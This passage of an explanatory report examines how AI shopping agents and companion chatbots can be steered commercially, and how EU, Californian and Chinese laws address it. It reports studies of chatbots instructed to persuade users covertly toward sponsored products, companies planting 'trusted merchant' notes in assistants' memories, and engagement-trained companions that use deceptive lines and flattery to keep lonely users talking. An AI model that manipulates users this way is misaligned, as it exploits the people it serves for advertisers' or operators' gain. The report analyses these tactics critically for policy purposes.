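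Profound, which sells software that tracks how AI agents treat brands, obtained what it says were Muse's shopping instructions in late September. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the instructions begin with saving the shopper money, but call it "imperative" that the top five products come from well-known sellers. Muse also discards products priced far below the normal range and by default checks at most three shops on the open web. A little-known shop with the cheapest washing machine could easily lose out.

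This isn't evidence that anyone paid for a better position, and well-known shops may well be safer. Profound also ran a small test of 50 shopping requests, in which Meta's own catalogue typically supplied about 95 percent of the candidates but only two of the six products Muse showed. Muse therefore didn't seem to favour the catalogue. Meta may have changed the instructions since.

Approving each purchase protects a user from unexpected purchases, but she may approve the quiet machine because her agent recommended it. OpenAI also plans to let people approve some purchases in advance, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

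### How well a chatbot can steer a purchase

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book that they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants either used a search engine or talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A fifth of the books on offer were randomly chosen to be sponsored, so about 20 percent of participants would have picked a sponsored book without any promotion.

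Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of correct guesses, with participants who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4 percent | 2.9 percent |
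| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2 percent | 17.9 percent |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 percent | 35.1 percent |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7 percent | 9.5 percent |

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. The labels had no significant effect on choices, although the researchers tested them on different people, two weeks after the unlabelled version. So OpenAI's rule that advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers probably protects users much more than its labels do. Sponsored Agents lack that protection because they represent a business. But someone who has clicked on an ad should at least know whose agent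 it is.

The models often promoted sponsored books by adding caveats to the alternatives or describing them flatly. Both predicted the choice of a sponsored book more strongly than personalised praise did. A user might notice a sales pitch that lists only the quiet machine's advantages, but she is less likely to notice that the basic machine got one dull sentence. The researchers produced this behaviour through instructions alone, without any training on users' ratings.

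Participants don't seem to have lost much. Those a chatbot had persuaded were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1. After learning about the promotion, about 5 percentage points fewer kept it. But the sponsored books were random picks from lists of popular titles, so they were probably about as good as the rest. A shop may pay to promote a washing machine because the machine wouldn't sell as well on its merits.

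*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which operator instructions gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight, and most recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper repeated the test on ten open models and two from OpenAI, and tried four requests that a user could add. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in OpenAI's. As the title suggests, a user can ask for a table, which puts the prices side by side but helps only if the cheaper option is included.

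An assistant could also steer her by asking how much noise matters but never asking about her budget. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with a synthetic test, so it provides no evidence of how people would respond.

Some newer models resist such instructions, as GPT-6.1-sol did in the refund experiment. This resistance can protect people from a shop that builds its assistant on someone else's model, but a company that trains its own model can train it to sell.

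### Companies that plant notes in memory

A business can also try to get recommended without paying the operator. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 prompts from 31 organisations that were meant to make AI assistants remember certain companies as trusted. If an appliance shop planted such a memory, the user's assistant might recommend the shop months later without an advertising label, because the operator would have no record of an ad.

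Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how often those attempts worked or changed what anyone bought. Success would also be hard to detect from outside, because the planted note would sit in one person's profile and a test of the same assistant on a new account would miss it.

A user could look for a note that a merchant planted, such as "trusts this shop", by reading her stored memories. But ChatGPT's summary may be incomplete, and she might mistake the note for something she had mentioned. It would help if assistants recorded where each memory came from and didn't save endorsements from text the user hadn't written.

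Other businesses pay openly to reach agents. *Time* magazine sells ads inside versions of its pages made for software to read, according to Digiday's briefing on Muse. Nobody has established what agents do with such ads. If an agent takes them into account, an advertiser could influence its recommendations even if the agent's operator sells no ads.

### Who pays and who keeps the profile

OpenAI argues that advertising supports free and cheap access for people who can't or won't pay for more. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and a little over 100 million paying subscribers, according to Infobae, so roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing. Charging all of them would exclude many who benefit from ChatGPT.

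PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that ChatGPT ads were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion in September. That is less than $1 a year per non-paying user. Meta's existing apps earn several hundred dollars a year from the average American user, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn even more, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Americans are worth more to advertisers than most people. Still, OpenAI has so much room to increase its ad revenue that it has a strong incentive to use its profiles more fully.

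A company that earns money from advertising has an incentive to learn more about its users. When Meta announced its plan for AI chats, an expert quoted by Roytburg (2025) warned that the next step would be bots designed to keep people talking. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue, but outsiders can't easily check this.

A company that earns money only from its users has no advertisers to please. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once argued for subscriptions, saying that when he pays for a service, "I know I'm not the product" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products*). Anthropic has used the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", as Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026) notes.

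People with money worries are the least likely to subscribe, so they will tend to use the version that advertisers pay for. ChatGPT's free option without ads allows fewer messages and may lack features such as image generation. Companies can also earn other income from subscribers. Meta, for example, could charge someone for Muse and also collect a fee from the shop they buy from.

Another remedy would let the user keep her own profile and share only what each task requires. An assistant choosing a washing machine needs to know her budget and the size of her kitchen, but not whom she has argued with. A portable profile would also make it easier to switch assistants. If teaching a new assistant about herself would take $100 worth of her time, her current one could cost her up to $100 in bad recommendations before switching became worthwhile. If she could move her profile in ten minutes, that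 limit might be a few dollars.

She has to notice the bad recommendations first, and in a study by Salvi and colleagues, only 22 percent of participants noticed any bias in a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. If she switches assistants, the import tools from Anthropic and Google move written memories, but not connected accounts or preferences stored in a model's weights, and they could carry over a planted note. Shops can also restrict which assistant she uses. The Indian Express reports that Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release, citing privacy and security, while steering customers towards its own assistant.

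Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts a user's data and conversations with a key only she holds, so that even Meta can't read them. That would protect well against advertisers and thieves who want the profile itself. But Meta would still write the agent's instructions, so the agent could use her profile to sell her the more expensive washing machine without Meta seeing the profile.

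## Laws on manipulation, engagement and personal profiles

Laws can limit an operator in ways that encryption can't. They can restrict what a company learns about a person, how it trains a model on people's behaviour, or how the finished model may influence that person. The main European and Californian laws mostly cover what companies learn and how their products behave. They cover much less of training, the stage at which Chai's reward model learned which replies keep people talking.

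| Law | Status | Learning about the user | Training on engagement | Influencing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Applies since 2018 | Yes | Only as a use of personal data | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Applies since February 2025 | No | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed September 2026 | Limits memory for minors | Not expressly | Yes, for minors |
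| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed November 2026 | Limits profiling for ads and prices | Not directly | Yes |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | Very little |
| California SB 1119 | Most duties start July 2027 | Yes, for children | Perhaps, through limits on children's data | Yes, for children |

### Profiles and inferred traits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like someone's economic situation, health, preferences or behaviour. An assistant that infers from a user's chats that she is short of money is profiling her, even if she never said so. The GDPR allows this if the company has a legal basis, such as her consent or its own legitimate interests. She can ask for a copy of her data, and if she objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company has to stop. The maximum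 fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Stricter rules apply to data that reveal traits such as health, politics, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation or union membership. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules also cover data that reveal such traits indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of someone's partner could have revealed that person's sexual orientation. A guess that a user is depressed therefore needs a stronger justification than a guess about her taste in music. Debt and loneliness aren't on the list. Meta excludes nearly the same traits from its ad targeting, which may be why it doesn't exclude debt.

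A list of sensitive subjects can't cover every cue a model might exploit, such as the favourite colour in the simulation with susceptible users. A user would also learn little from a copy of her data if her profile were an embedding like those in PRISM-X.

### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI. According to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on them two days later. Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

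The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the two bans that concern influence as complementary. A regulator has to prove every element of at least one.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion of behaviour | Materially distorts behaviour by impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Materially distorts behaviour |
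| Harm | Causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | The same |

Suppose a companion chatbot has learned to recognise when a user is lonely. On nights when she is, it responds to her saying she's going to bed by telling her there is something it has never told anyone, and she stays up for two more hours. Its operator trained it to prolong conversations but gave it no instructions about loneliness.

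**Technique.** The chatbot has no secret, so the reply is deceptive. A subtler chatbot might ask about her childhood on nights when she is lonely and let her go to bed on other nights. That question contains nothing false, and the operator could argue that nobody had purposefully manipulated her.

**Distortion.** She stayed up when she had meant to sleep. The ban covers systems with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the operator wanted to keep her up. The operator's own A/B tests might show how much longer such replies make people stay. A regulator would find it harder to show that the reply impaired her judgement, because the operator could argue that she was enjoying herself.

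Months of lost sleep that made a user lose her job would probably count as significant harm, though one late night wouldn't. But she might have slept badly even without the chatbot. Company averages could also hide the problem. If the chatbot keeps 2 percent of its users up for an extra two hours, the average user loses only 2.4 minutes of sleep.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, can apply without a deceptive technique, but loneliness by itself is not one of the vulnerabilities it lists. It would be easier to apply to a lonely user if she were 15, or if the chatbot used her debts to push her into a ruinous loan.

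The case under Article 5(1)(a) is therefore plausible if the chatbot lies to her for months and the lies harm her. The article usually wouldn't cover ordinary training for engagement. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from a European consumer organisation, calls the Act's safeguards on manipulation and dependency "feeble".

The Act also largely doesn't cover the decision to reward long conversations. According to Privacy World (2025), the guidelines explain that the Act doesn't apply to development, including training, before a system goes on the market. Real-world testing doesn't get the same exemption. That could matter for a company like Chai, which tested its reward models on people already using its app.

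### Europe's proposals for children and shoppers

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, whose Article 14 comes much closer to addressing the lonely user's problem. It would require companion chatbots and general conversational chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, says this focus on how the relationship is designed is new, since existing EU rules on online platforms require safety for minors only in general terms. Fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

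A regulator would no longer have to show that a single reply caused significant harm, but it would have to decide when attachment becomes dependency. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them, and promises to always be there. None of these messages looks harmful on its own. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

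The Digital Fairness Act would cover adults too. The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that there is no timeline for this. The proposal would ban dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate people. It would also stop all traders from targeting ads by profiling minors or using sensitive personal data, a rule that currently applies to online platforms.

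Companies would have to let people turn off addictive design features. techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act* lists daily bonuses, reminder notifications and autoplay among those covered. Critics think this asks too much of users. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) makes this objection for the campaign group European Digital Rights. Some members of the European Parliament want addictive features off until a user asks for them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

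Engaging features can also be harder to switch off in chatbots. A company can easily provide a switch for notifications, and Chai could have provided one for its 2023 reward model, which chose among finished replies. But Meta trained its AI characters' engaging habits into the model's weights, so there is no separate component to switch off.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act is more useful in the washing machine example. An assistant that recommends the quiet machine because the shop pays a fee probably doesn't break Article 5 of the AI Act, since "This one won't wake your flatmate" is true and losing $20 isn't significant harm. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 of the proposal would require the agent's provider to disclose any payment for proposing a contract and get the user's confirmation, even if she had told the agent to buy things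 without asking.

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels did not significantly change what people chose. Disclosure would probably work better if the agent also had to show the best option it wasn't paid to recommend. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not cover an assistant that arranges a bad loan.

### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

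An earlier version of California's law would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a California Legislature analysis. That would have applied to much of what Chai's reward model did. The law that passed lacks a comparable ban on manipulative engagement techniques, but newer laws in Washington and Oregon include one (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Both also let individuals sue, though LexBlog reports that only Oregon's provides fixed damages that people can claim without proving how much they lost.

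California then passed what looks like the strongest of these state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that the death by suicide of a teenager named Adam Raine inspired it; his mother says a chatbot coached him. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes several that bear on engagement and profiles:

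- **Defaults.** Memory between conversations and push notifications are off for children, with some exceptions on memory from age 16. Use stops after one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
- **Behaviour.** Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, or using excessive flattery.
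- **Data.** Operators can't sell what children reveal or use it to target ads. They can use it only for purposes such as providing the service the child asked for, safety and legal compliance.

The data rule may be the closest any of these American laws comes to regulating training. An operator might argue that it needs a reward model trained on children's conversations to provide the service the children asked for, but the argument would probably be weak. No court has yet interpreted the rule.

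Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost an operator $50 million. Families can also sue, but only over some of the law's duties and only for actual harm. Mondaq's *California Opens the Courthouse Door* notes that emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which the law doesn't define. A child who has slept badly and seen less of her friends might not meet that standard.

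These rules limit what companies learn about children, but to apply them, an operator must either find out every user's age or protect everyone as if they were children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that apps will mostly receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system, while website users may have to undergo facial analysis or show identification.

Adults get much less protection. If the user with money worries lives in California and her operator has established that she is an adult, neither state law stops a companion from flattering her or talking her out of going to bed.

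### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules cover adults as well as children. Five government bodies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Just Security reports that they apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style and sustain an emotional interaction, but exempt ordinary customer service and question-answering tools. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authorities had identified emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users as risks that existing rules didn't fully address.

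Article 10 sets requirements for how providers design these services, and Article 14 bans some services. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave. That would help users who can't find the exit button, but the woman in the Chai example knew how to close the app and stayed because the chatbot gave her a reason to.

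### What a regulator can find out

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave the seven companies 45 days to answer questions about subjects including how they make money from engagement and how they process users' messages and generate replies. People outside a company usually see only what its chatbot writes, but a company that uses a reward model to predict whether someone will keep chatting could hardly answer these questions honestly without mentioning it. The orders themselves don't restrict engagement training, because the FTC issued them under a power meant for studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

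An inspector who reads the training objective could still miss a problem. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, an inspector reading the list of rewards would have found one based on users' thumbs ratings, which sounds harmless, but the flattery appeared in the model's behaviour. Testing behaviour alone can also fail, because an inspector with a few new accounts could easily miss a model that targets only 2 percent of users.

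A regulator therefore needs both kinds of evidence, and ideally the results of the company's A/B tests. Adam's Law offers one opportunity to collect it, because it requires operators to commission independent child safety audits, the first by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. If two children send the same message about going to bed, and the chatbot lets the one with a cheerful profile go but tells the one with a lonely profile that it will miss her, the auditor has good evidence of targeting without having to prove intent.

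### Whether broad rules would block helpful personalisation

Companies object that rules like these also remove things people value. Newsom signed a California law on social media feeds the same day as Adam's Law. Meta responded by telling CBS News that it also uses personalisation to give teenagers content suited to their age. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that ordinary business chatbots could fall under Washington's broad definition as they become more conversational. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that parental controls suit families' different needs better than sweeping restrictions.

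Memory is the hardest case. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would by default stop chatbots from drawing on a minor's earlier conversations. Roeingh notes that a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts last night may need the chatbot to remember them today. The proposal makes an exception where memory is necessary for safety, but a system can't always tell in advance which facts will matter for safety, such as a nut allergy that becomes relevant when the child asks for a recipe.

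But a chatbot can often ask for such facts when it needs them, as Wu and colleagues' system did, instead of storing them. California's defaults also let parents turn memory on, which gives ITIF part of what it wants. The bans on discouraging breaks or encouraging emotional reliance limit useful help even less, because a chatbot can help with homework or suggest a safe recipe without doing either.

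Still, the case for restricting memory is weaker if the main purpose is to prevent attachment, because memory contributed little to attachment in the five-day and four-week trials. All the participants in those trials were adults, and children may respond differently. Turning memory off might do more to reduce how much children reveal and how readily a chatbot agrees with them.
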